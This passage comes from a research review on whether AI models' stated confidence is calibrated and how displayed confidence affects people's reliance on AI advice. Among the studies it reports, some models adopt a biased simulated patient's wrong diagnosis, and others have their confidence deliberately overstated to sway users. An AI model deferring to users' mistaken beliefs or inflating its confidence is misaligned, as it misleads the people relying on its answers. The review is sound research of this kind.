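Four of the six models were underconfident on average. However, a match between a model's average confidence and its accuracy is weak evidence of calibration. GPT-5.6 Sol made only three errors, and a model that reported 98% confidence for every answer would have done equally well on this measure.

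Sánchez also ran a harder test, with 41 questions about financial documents that the models had to find and combine. The models got 83–89% right when the folder held only the relevant documents, and 68–81% when it also held irrelevant ones. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, so their stated confidence would not help users decide which answers to check. The test is small, and some of its conclusions depend on how the automatic grader judged the answers.

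In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks. Thirteen problems were excluded because they were already solved or badly stated. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine of the remaining 87 problems, or 10%.

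The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for always stating 50%. Always stating 10% would have scored about 0.09. The forecasts were still informative. The model solved two of the 42 problems it gave a 50–59% chance of solving, and three of the eight it gave 80–89%. A solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, though that figure is rough because there were only nine successes. A mathematician could use the forecasts to decide which problem to give the model first, but taking them as literal probabilities would be badly misleading.

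The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The model kept only problems with forecasts of at least 50%, and selecting the most optimistic forecasts picks out many that are too optimistic. Predicting success on an unsolved problem is also harder than judging a finished answer. But overconfidence is common on more ordinary questions too, and Sun and colleagues found it in all five models they tested. The first premise therefore holds in a weak form. Recent models' confidence is often somewhat informative, but how far a user can trust it depends on the model and the difficulty of the task.

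### Do models share the biases they would correct?

Language models learn from text written by people, so they might have picked up human biases. Early tests of anchoring suggested that they had. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o forecasting questions from an online game, such as what the temperature in Ottawa would be on Sunday. Each question came with a useful fact and then either a low or a high hint, such as one player's guess of 60°F or another's of 76°F. In 151 of 162 comparisons, the models' average answers moved in the direction of the hint.

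Asking the models to reason step by step, ignore the hint or reflect on their answer did not reliably stop hints from swaying their answers. Lou and Sun recommend giving a model hints from several angles so that no single one dominates. Many of their hints were informative, though, such as a share's lowest price in the previous week, so a shift in the models' answers does not by itself prove a bias.

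Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used a measure that allows a comparison with people:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An anchoring index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means that estimates moved as far as the anchor did. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment, the index was (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. Studies of people usually find an index of 0.4 to 0.6.

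Huang and colleagues asked eleven models, for instance, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. The average anchoring index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 0.62 for a very small version of Llama. Irrelevant numbers usually had less effect. In one example, a slot machine stopped on 114 before a question about the weight of a pelican. Across both kinds of anchor, 22% to 61% of questions showed a clear effect, depending on the model. Reasoning reduced anchoring more than the other remedies did, but none eliminated it.

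Newer models do much better on textbook tests of bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models for several classic biases. Numbers from a random generator had only a small average effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, but a large one on Qwen3-8B, a small open model with an anchoring index of about 0.95. The anchoring test was less revealing for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini because they could answer many of the questions from memory, without relying on the anchor.

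Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. Jhang told the models how a situation had turned out, then asked them to set that aside and estimate the outcome's probability from the situation alone. People in such experiments typically guess too high. GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini gave lower probabilities than when they had not seen the outcome, perhaps because they overcorrected. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's estimates were about four percentage points higher.

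The models made almost no errors on base-rate problems like the earlier one about a rare disease when the numbers were clearly laid out. Small models still made sizable errors in a pilot that put the numbers into a story. On average, GPT-4o-mini's answers were off by 11 percentage points and Qwen3-8B's by 30.

Another classic mistake is to rate two things together as more likely than one of them alone, such as thinking someone is more likely to be a truck driver and a birdwatcher than to be a truck driver. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 made this error in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people.

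Jhang mainly asked whether averaging several of one's own estimates, which can help people, also helps models. The models gave five weighted estimates instead of one. The method reduced Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34, but raised that of gpt-oss-120b, the other open model, from 0.04 to 0.20. Of 45 planned tests, only one found an effect clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. In that test, gpt-oss-120b rated how likely an outcome was after being told that outcome, and the method increased its error by about ten percentage points.

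All of these models still shifted their probabilities strongly toward one of two options when a question mentioned that an informed adviser favored it. That is reasonable if the adviser knows something relevant, but the person offering a chatbot an opinion is often the one whose judgment needs correcting.

### When the user's belief steers the answer

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested language models in consultations with simulated patients. GPT-4o-mini played the patient in cases taken from 1,273 multiple-choice questions in a data set based on the US medical licensing exam. In the standard version, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient believed in a plausible wrong answer from the start, stressed the details that supported it and played down the others, but left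 nothing out. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of four answers.

| Model | Neutral patient: right | Biased patient: right | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
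| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

The models' errors tended to match the patient's belief. Each question had three wrong options, so about a third of errors would match by chance. The actual share ranged from 47% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose overall accuracy was no better than random guessing.

Simple fixes helped little. Telling the models to watch for patient bias changed accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 percentage points, and telling them to separate facts from opinions made four of the six models worse. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects helped every model, but by no more than 5.5 points. Making the models' output less random didn't help.

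The problem is probably smaller for someone using a current chatbot, because these models are old and the patients were unusually stubborn. A reasoning model from 2024, o1-mini, lost only about two points under the same conditions. This also suggests a biased patient's account still contained most of the information needed for a diagnosis.

Calibration tests can miss this problem entirely, because they normally use neutral questions. Take again the user who is right on 60 of 100 two-option questions and the AI that is right on 80, with independent errors. The AI states 80% confidence every time, so it is calibrated. Now suppose that the user mentions their own answer first, and that in half of the cases where the AI would have disagreed, it adopts the user's answer instead:

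| | AI answers independently | AI adopts the user's answer in half of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| User wrong, AI disagrees | 32 | 16 |
| User wrong, AI agrees | 8 | 24 |
| User right, AI agrees | 48 | 54 |
| User right, AI disagrees | 12 | 6 |
| AI right in total | 80 | 70 |

The AI now has 16 chances to correct the user instead of 32, and it confirms 24 of the user's errors instead of 8, each time with 80% confidence. When the two agree, their answer is right 69% of the time, down from 86%. The AI would still appear perfectly calibrated in a test on neutral questions.

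Recalibrating the AI on real conversations would lower its stated confidence to 70%, which would be accurate on average. But it would not restore the 16 lost corrections, so the AI's independence from the user's opinion matters at least as much here as its stated confidence.

A user can keep the AI's answer independent of their own by asking a neutral question and not sharing their answer until the AI has replied. In many human-first experiments, the researchers prepare the advice in advance, so participants' answers can't influence it. These experiments may therefore overstate the benefit of AI advice in ordinary conversations, where people often mention what they already think.

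Patients can hardly describe their symptoms without revealing what they suspect, so Zuo and colleagues had one model talk to the patient and o1-mini make the diagnosis from the transcript. With biased patients, this raised accuracy by 10 to 39 percentage points for five of the six models, but lowered it by one point for GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from o1-mini being better at diagnosis in general. The patient's bias still reduced accuracy somewhat, as the paired systems were right in 64–76% of cases with biased patients and 78–85% with neutral ones.

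## Does showing calibrated confidence reduce overreliance?

An AI whose confidence is informative and whose errors are independent still helps only if people use that confidence well. In most experiments, people follow advice more often when the AI expresses more confidence in it. This reduces overreliance only if the AI expresses less confidence when it is wrong.

### A large gain on logic puzzles

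The clearest benefit comes from the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues described earlier, in which 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with a scripted AI that was right on half of them. The AI was still more accurate than people working alone, who got about 26% right in a pilot study.

The advice on eight puzzles was "calibrated", which the paper defines as right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven others it was "miscalibrated", meaning wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The advice on the remaining five was labeled medium confidence.

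On the "calibrated" puzzles, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first answer and the final one (95% confidence interval 18 to 23). On the "miscalibrated" puzzles it rose by only 2 points (0 to 4). The paper's other measures also favor the "calibrated" advice:

| | "Calibrated" | "Miscalibrated" | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance (ratio) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
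| Underreliance (ratio) | 0.54 | 6.29 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |
| Appropriate reliance (share of cases) | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Perceived usefulness (1–4) | 2.21 | 2.09 | 2.48 | 2.24 | 1.87 |

The first two rows are ratios, not percentages. An overreliance of 0.46 means that when the AI was wrong, participants gave up roughly 46 right answers for every 100 they kept, or a little under a third. At 0.14, they gave up about one in eight. An underreliance of 0.54 means participants kept about a third of their wrong answers when the AI offered the right one. At 6.29, they kept more than four in five.

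### Calibration or a confident label?

Overreliance can occur only when the advice is wrong, and the paper counts wrong advice as miscalibrated exactly when it comes with high confidence. The "miscalibrated" and high-confidence columns therefore describe the same answers, which is why both show 0.46. The "calibrated" and low-confidence columns both show 0.14 for the same reason. The underreliance figures also come in nearly identical pairs (0.54 and 0.53, 6.29 and 5.96). By the paper's definitions, the figures in each pair should match exactly, and it is unclear why they don't.

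What the experiment found, then, is that people follow wrong advice more often when it sounds sure, and right advice less often when it sounds unsure. A simple calculation shows that this is enough to produce the difference in accuracy. Imagine someone who gets 26% of the puzzles right alone and goes only by the label. When the AI disagrees with them, they accept 60% of high-confidence suggestions and 15% of low-confidence ones. If half the advice in each category is right, their accuracy changes by:

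"calibrated" puzzles: (0.60 × 74 − 0.15 × 26) / 2 = +20 percentage points

"miscalibrated" puzzles: (0.15 × 74 − 0.60 × 26) / 2 = −2 percentage points

This person comes close to the actual results without any sense of how well calibrated the AI is. The real participants did somewhat better because they did not go by the label alone. They accepted roughly two-thirds of the high-confidence suggestions that would have corrected them, but under a third of those that would have misled them. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when confidence and correctness didn't match, citing the slightly higher usefulness ratings for "calibrated" advice. A simpler explanation is that the solution to a logic puzzle is easier to check than to find.

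No participant used a calibrated AI, or even one whose confidence was very informative. Everyone saw the same mix of high and low confidence labels, of which eight were helpful and seven were misleading. The researchers separated the two kinds afterward, which a user could do only by already knowing the answers. An AI that gave only helpful labels would distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, which is far more than calibration requires.

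Even a calibrated AI would give some of the advice that the paper calls miscalibrated, because about one in five of its answers at 80% confidence would be wrong. Calibrating an overconfident AI makes confident errors rarer, but the experiment gives no reason to think that the remaining errors would be less persuasive.

The design has other weaknesses. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same label on each, so each combination of label and correctness was tested on only a handful of puzzles. Any differences in difficulty between those puzzles would also affect the comparison. This may have happened, since overreliance on wrong advice was lower with medium confidence (0.07) than with low confidence (0.14), although a medium label should be more persuasive. To prevent early distrust, the first three suggestions were always right and never "miscalibrated", which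 may have taught participants to believe the labels.

Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that using fixed items in a fixed order is a problem, and recommend random ordering and probabilistic calibration in future studies. They also note that logic puzzles may not represent medicine, finance or law, that verbal labels may work differently from percentages, and that they did not account for participants' reasoning ability or experience with AI. They still present their results as a caution against deliberately exaggerating an AI's confidence, though Vodrahalli and colleagues had found that doing so could sometimes help.

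### How much discrimination is worth

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, study discrimination directly. They imagine a person who is right with probability p on every question and who knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. This person follows the AI whenever its chance of being right is higher than p. If the AI is right with probability a overall, the person's final accuracy is:

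accuracy = p × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

Here d is the distance, in standard deviations, between the AI's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value, and r marks the confidence at which the person should switch to the AI's answer. The first term covers the questions where the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers those where they follow the AI and it is right.

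A less accurate AI can be the better assistant if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time. One AI is also right 70% of the time, and it gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one in 92% of comparisons (d = 2). Another AI is right 80% of the time but does so in only 64% of comparisons (d = 0.5). The formula gives a final accuracy of 84% with the first AI and 81% with the second.

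The formula does not include calibration because this ideal person corrects for any consistent exaggeration. Calibration still matters to users who take the numbers at face value.

Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of colored dots and judged which color was most common. The AI's accuracy and discrimination varied between participants. Better discrimination led to better decisions, and in some cases a less accurate AI with better discrimination helped people more than a more accurate one. This supports reading the puzzle experiment as a study of discrimination, though people judging dots have little knowledge of their own to check the advice against.

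### Showing confidence or hiding it

The puzzle experiment can't show whether displaying confidence is better than leaving it out, because every participant saw confidence labels. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) made that comparison. In the study, 135 people sorted 192 distorted images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and oven, before and after seeing advice from an image classifier. Each participant worked with one of three classifiers: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. About half the participants saw the classifier's confidence as shades of green, and the other half saw only its top answer. Everyone learned the correct answer after each image.

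| Classifier | Odds of a right final answer when confidence was shown | Odds of changing one's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as accurate | No clear difference | 41% higher |
| More accurate than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These effects are modest. If people would otherwise be right 80% of the time, raising their odds of being right by 14% would bring them to 82%, and lowering those odds by 23% would bring them to about 75%.

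With the best classifier, showing people the classifier's confidence made them more accurate and less likely to change their answers, especially answers they had been sure of. This is consistent with reduced overreliance. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that without confidence scores, people know only that the classifier is good in general, so they defer to it even when they have good reason to trust themselves.

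The least accurate classifier had the opposite effect. It was also the worst calibrated of the three, and the researchers suspect that its confidence misled people, but they can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of poor accuracy. People who saw confidence also saw every category that the classifier considered plausible, while the others saw only one. The extra suggestions alone might have led people to change their answers. Each of the six groups had only 20 to 24 people, and the analysis adjusted for how distorted the images were but not for differences between participants.

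### Why better-adjusted trust may not improve decisions

An older experiment found that showing calibrated confidence can change how people use an AI without making them more accurate. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict other people's incomes with help from a well-calibrated model. When participants could see the model's confidence, they switched to its answer more often when that confidence was high, mainly above 80%. People should respond to calibrated confidence this way, but the joint accuracy of people and model did not improve.

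The likely reason is that the model and the participants found the same cases hard. Low confidence tells people not to rely on the AI, but that helps only if they have something better to rely on. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of fifty easy cases and 60% of fifty hard ones, and reports exactly those probabilities. A person gets 68 of the 100 cases right alone and uses their own judgment whenever the AI reports 60%:

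| | Person's accuracy on the AI's easy cases | On its hard cases | Right if the person always follows the AI | Right if they take over the hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cases are hard for both | 80% | 56% | 75 | 73 |
| AI's hard cases are no harder for the person | 68% | 68% | 75 | 79 |

Both rows have the same AI and the same overall accuracy for the person. In the first row, the person responds to the AI's confidence and gets slightly fewer answers right than if they had followed it blindly. They avoid some of the AI's errors, so a count of overreliance would fall, but they replace even more of its right answers with wrong ones. In the second row, the person responds to the AI's confidence in the same way and gains four right answers.

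Vaccaro and colleagues found similar results in a broader review of 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. According to a summary in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), the combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and showing the AI's confidence did not improve their performance. But outperforming the better of the two is a demanding standard. A person whose accuracy rises from 60% to 78% with help from an AI that is right 80% of the time would still fall short. The review is strong evidence against expecting confidence displays to make a team better than its best member, but weak evidence about whether they reduce overreliance.

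### Do people notice miscalibration?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether users can tell when an AI is overconfident, which would let them discount its answers. In two experiments with 126 people each, participants judged whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered first, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and could revise their own answer. People working alone were right about 65% of the time.

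The AI was right on 70% of the photos in every group. Only its average confidence differed, at 60%, 70% or 80%. Individual scores were within 15 points of the group's average. Unlike the puzzle experiment, this one changed the AI's calibration for a whole series of answers while holding its accuracy constant.

In the first experiment, participants practiced on ten photos without learning which answers were right. When the researchers then asked about the AI's calibration, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one described it correctly. Most thought its confidence was about right. It would be hard to do better, because an AI's accuracy over ten photos typically varies by about 14 percentage points by chance alone, more than the 10-point gap they had to detect.

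In the second experiment, the researchers told participants at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback after every practice photo and an overall accuracy score at the end. About three-quarters of participants with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly. Everyone then judged 30 more photos without feedback:

| Participants | AI's average confidence | Followed the advice | Overreliance | Underreliance | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
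|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told | 60% | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| Not told | 70% | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| Not told | 80% | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| Told | 60% | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| Told | 70% | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| Told | 80% | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

(The paper's rates of overreliance and underreliance are useful for comparing these groups with each other, but not with other studies.)

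Participants whom the researchers had not told followed the AI more often when it was more confident. But they gained most from the AI with the middle level of confidence, which matched its accuracy. They accepted more wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and rejected more correct advice when it was underconfident. This is better evidence for calibration than the puzzle experiment, because a general tendency to follow confident advice can't by itself explain why the middle group did best. A moderate rate of following advice may still have suited this task, regardless of whether the AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

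The gains also suggest that people and the AI made different mistakes. Adding 11.9 points to the average for people working alone gives about 77%, above the AI's 70%. The researchers chose in advance which photos the AI would get wrong, so some of its errors may have been on photos that people found easy. A real image classifier might make the same mistakes as its users, as the income model apparently did.

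Telling participants that the AI was overconfident reduced overreliance from 41% to 32%, but underreliance rose from 73% to 80% and the gain in accuracy barely changed. Informed participants followed the overconfident AI less often (46%) than others followed the well-calibrated one (59%), although both AIs were right equally often, so they did more than subtract ten points from each confidence score. They also rated the overconfident AI's predictions as less trustworthy than uninformed participants did.

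People who learned that their AI was underconfident had a reason to trust it more, but they followed it only slightly more often than uninformed participants did, and the difference was not statistically significant. They seem to have taken "miscalibrated" to mean "unreliable", whichever way the error went. Li and colleagues suggest a social explanation, in which people see overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill. The wording of the warning may also have contributed, because its example of an overconfident AI was one that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

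More experience may work better than a warning. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI's answer was right, with feedback after each judgment. At the start, people with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten rounds, they accepted 19%, almost the same as people with an AI whose confidence was not inflated. People with an underconfident AI also learned to correct for it.

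However, the task was unusually favorable to learning. The AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have correctly judged whether the AI was right or wrong on 97% of them. Participants also had no useful judgment of their own to weigh against it, because they were asked which color of dots was more common when the numbers were secretly equal. In the city experiment, by contrast, users had opinions of their own, and even those who received feedback got it on only ten photos. When Li and Steyvers reversed the AI's confidence, so that lower confidence meant it was more likely to be right, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

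### When experts have other evidence

Confidence has less influence when people have more information. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in 24 competitive matches. Teams could consult two AIs from a pool of 16, which other participants had built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of 1,440 answers, a team agreed on a guess, saw each AI's answer with its confidence and an explanation, and then made a final choice.

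The teams' first guesses were right 43% of the time, and their final answers were right 82% of the time. Choosing one of the two AIs at random would have given the right answer 59% of the time, and always knowing which one to believe would have raised that to only 78%, so the players were adding knowledge of their own.

An AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether a team changed its answer. A researcher with trivia experience watched recordings of the matches and noted what teams mentioned when they revised an answer. In 55% of these cases, teams followed an answer on which both AIs agreed, and in about a third they relied on their own knowledge. They relied on confidence scores in only about 2%. The breakdown in the paper's appendix implies that this was about 11 decisions, six of them right, so the accuracy of those choices is very uncertain.

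The teams had good reason to be wary of the confidence scores, because the AIs came from different builders and 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Even if each AI's scores had ranked its own answers well, a team couldn't have used them to choose between the two AIs' answers. Gor and colleagues recommend putting confidence on a common scale when people consult several models.

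By the paper's measures, overreliance (1.7%) and underreliance (3.9%) were both rare. Those averages include many easy decisions, such as when an AI agreed with a team that was already right. Teams gave up a correct guess in 13% of the 62 cases where neither AI supported it. Agreement with a wrong guess was more harmful. In the 31 cases where one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other had the right answer, teams kept their wrong answer 65% of the time.

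The study did not randomly hide or vary the confidence scores, so it can't show what calibrated scores would have done. A confident AI may also have written better explanations or had easier questions. But when the AIs disagreed, the teams got better at picking the right one, from 27% of the time early on to 75% later, presumably because they had learned which AIs and kinds of explanation to trust.

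## Must the stated confidence match the AI's accuracy?

People may not respond as they should to an AI's stated confidence, even when it is calibrated. If they routinely give the AI's advice too little weight, exaggerated confidence could bring them closer to the right decision than accurate confidence would. People might also learn from experience how often the AI is right at each confidence level, and then it would hardly matter whether answers given with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time. Experiments give some support to both ideas.

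### Overstating confidence on purpose

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, chose an AI's stated confidence for its effect on people rather than to match the AI's accuracy. To collect data on how people use advice, they first had 246 Americans each answer 32 two-option questions on one of four tasks. Participants moved a pointer along a scale with one answer at each end and complete uncertainty in the middle. They then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The "AI" advice was really the average response of earlier participants.

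| Task | People alone: right | With roughly calibrated advice: right | AI: right | Disagreements in which the AI is right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art period of a painting | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% | 84% |
| City in a photo | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% | 74% |
| Sarcasm in a Reddit comment | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 57% |
| Income from census data | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 60% |

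(The last column is a calculation from the accuracies of people and the AI.)

In about half of cases, people did not move the pointer after seeing the advice. The researchers therefore modeled the use of advice in two stages. One small neural network predicted whether a person would move the pointer, and another predicted how far those who did would move it. Both used the person's first response, the advice, and details such as age and education.

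Vodrahalli and colleagues then searched for the display that would lead these simulated people to the best final responses. They worked with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 at 50% and about 1.4 at 80%. For whichever answer the AI favors:

displayed log-odds = α × AI's log-odds + β

The factor α stretches or shrinks differences in confidence, and β adds a fixed boost. With α = 1 and β = 1, 60% would appear as 80%, and 80% as 92%. The AI's answer stays the same. The search produced a large β, so even answers that the AI barely favored appeared with considerable confidence, probably because people tend to ignore hesitant advice.

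To test this on real people, the researchers recruited 50 more Americans for each task and randomly showed each person either the original confidence or the overstated confidence. Overstated confidence improved accuracy more on nearly all the tasks, with the largest gains on paintings and cities. Among 100 people in the UK, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with overstated confidence on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. Across both countries, the difference in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

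These groups are small, with about 25 people seeing each version of a task. The UK figures also compare final accuracy, not improvement, so part of the 8.5-point difference could come from one group already being better at art history.

### Why the exaggeration helped

Overstating an AI's confidence can improve a person's decisions. Suppose someone takes an AI's advice only if its confidence exceeds their own by more than ten percentage points. They are 70% sure of one answer and the AI is 75% sure of the other. If both are calibrated and their errors are independent, the AI is right in 56% of such disagreements and the person in 44%. The person still keeps their own answer, because the AI's confidence is only five points higher. If the AI displayed 81%, they would switch and be right 56% of the time. But they may then feel 81% sure, so exaggeration can reduce underreliance while making people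 overconfident.

Whether overstated confidence helps depends on how much better the AI is than its user. On the paintings, if errors are independent, the AI is right in 84% of disagreements, so of every ten extra suggestions that people accept, about eight will correct an error and two will cause one. In the city experiment by Li and colleagues, where overstated confidence made the advice less useful, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 70%. By the same calculation, between five and six of every ten extra suggestions would correct an error and the rest would cause one. People in that experiment were already somewhat selective about which advice they took, so the extra suggestions they accepted were probably worse than average.

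The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other. Vodrahalli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Overstating the AI's confidence raised final accuracy by 3.1 points when the AI was right 85% of the time, 1.9 points at 79% and 0.7 points at 75%.

A further test, on paintings, suggests that people mainly needed a push toward the AI. The researchers divided 100 Americans among four displays, two of which showed the same confidence for every answer:

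| Confidence shown | People | First answers right | Final answers right | Adjusted gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly calibrated | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 |
| Overstated | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 |
| 75% for every answer | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 |
| 97.5% for every answer | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 |

The adjusted gain averages the improvement over different levels of first response, because the groups' first responses differed. By this measure, a constant stated confidence of 97.5% did as well as the fitted display, even though it didn't show people which answers to doubt. Every group still finished well below the 90% that people could have reached by copying the AI each time.

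An accurate description of the AI might have had the same effect. The researchers told participants in the first round that the advice was about 80% accurate, and apparently told later participants the same. But the AI was right on 90% of the paintings and 87% of the cities, the two tasks with the largest gains. The exaggerated confidence may have partly made up for this understatement.

The original confidence was not perfectly calibrated either, with an expected calibration error of 0.074. Where it was too low, some of the "overstatement" corrected the underconfidence.

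This result was one of the puzzles that led Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez to their theorem about rational users, but the theorem can't explain it. The fitted display kept the AI's answers in the same order, from least to most confident, so a rational user could follow the same monotone rules with either display. The difference must come from how real people react to numbers.

### Correcting for how people weigh probabilities

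Psychologists have a standard description of one such reaction. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, used the theory's weighting function to estimate how a stated probability p feels:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

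If γ is 1, people take probabilities at face value. Smaller values of γ mean more distortion. The researchers used 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. For a stated 90%, the formula gives 0.928 / (0.928 + 0.195)^1.41 = 0.79, so 90% feels like about 79%.

To cancel the distortion, Nizri and colleagues ran the AI's calibrated probabilities through an approximate inverse of this function before displaying them:

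| Calibrated probability | How it feels if shown unchanged | What the corrected display shows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 5% |
| 30% | 33% | 26% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% |
| 70% | 60% | 85% |
| 90% | 79% | almost 100% |

The approximation overshoots at the top of the range. The paper's formulas imply that an exact inverse would show a calibrated 90% as 97%, while the approximation makes it look practically certain, even though such an event fails to happen one time in ten.

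The researchers tested the correction in two experiments with 20 cases per person. In the first, 150 people saw the predicted chance of rain on a given day in Australia and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people acted as loan officers. They read about a borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. Everyone learned the outcome after each case and rated their trust in the system.

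Each experiment had five groups, with 30 people per group in the rain experiment and 35 in the loan experiment. Four groups saw uncalibrated predictions, calibrated predictions, or corrected versions of either. The fifth saw corrected predictions followed by outcomes the researchers had drawn at random.

For each person, Nizri and colleagues calculated the correlation between the predictions and the ratings. Calibration alone barely changed the correlation, raising it marginally for rain and lowering it slightly for loans. Calibrated predictions with the correction produced the highest correlation in both experiments. Their advantage over the other groups was statistically significant, except on loans, where correcting the uncalibrated predictions did about as well. Trust was lowest in the group with random outcomes and did not differ significantly among the other four.

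The null result for calibration is not very surprising, because there was little miscalibration to correct. Before calibration, the expected calibration error was only 0.089 for rain and 0.064 for loans. A change of six to nine percentage points is hard to detect in five-point ratings from 30 or 35 people per group.

The benefit of the correction is also uncertain, because a higher correlation with the AI's predictions does not mean better decisions. People who copied a bad model exactly would have a perfect correlation. In the rain experiment, no rating was right or wrong, since canceling a picnic at a 30% chance of rain is sensible for some people and not for others.

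The loan experiment did have a best strategy, which was to rate a loan 5 whenever repayment was more likely than not and 1 whenever it was less likely. Participants gained 10 cents for rating a loan 5 if the borrower repaid it and lost 10 cents if not. The amounts were half as large for a rating of 4, and the gains and losses were reversed for ratings of 1 and 2. Someone whose ratings rose smoothly with the predictions would have a higher correlation but a smaller bonus. The paper gives an average bonus of 31 cents but doesn't compare the groups' earnings.

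If the weighting function is right, the distortion would rarely change which loan decision seems best. It would do so only when the actual chance of repayment is between 50% and about 56%, which feels like less than half. Misweighted probabilities matter more when the right cutoff is far from 50%, as when a surgeon operates only if success is at least 90% likely.

The correction also spreads the predictions out, which can raise a correlation by itself. If people's ratings follow the displayed numbers plus random noise, spreading the numbers out by 30% could raise a correlation from 0.71 to 0.79. The group with random outcomes saw similarly extreme numbers but had a lower correlation, so people were also responding to the AI's track record. But Nizri and colleagues did not test other ways of spreading the numbers out, which might have worked just as well.

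### Learning to read a miscalibrated AI

Another possibility is to leave the numbers alone and let people learn what they mean. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers described earlier, the 200 participants improved on average over 50 rounds of feedback, whichever AI they had:

| AI's confidence | Right judgments in rounds 1–10 | Right judgments in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
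| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
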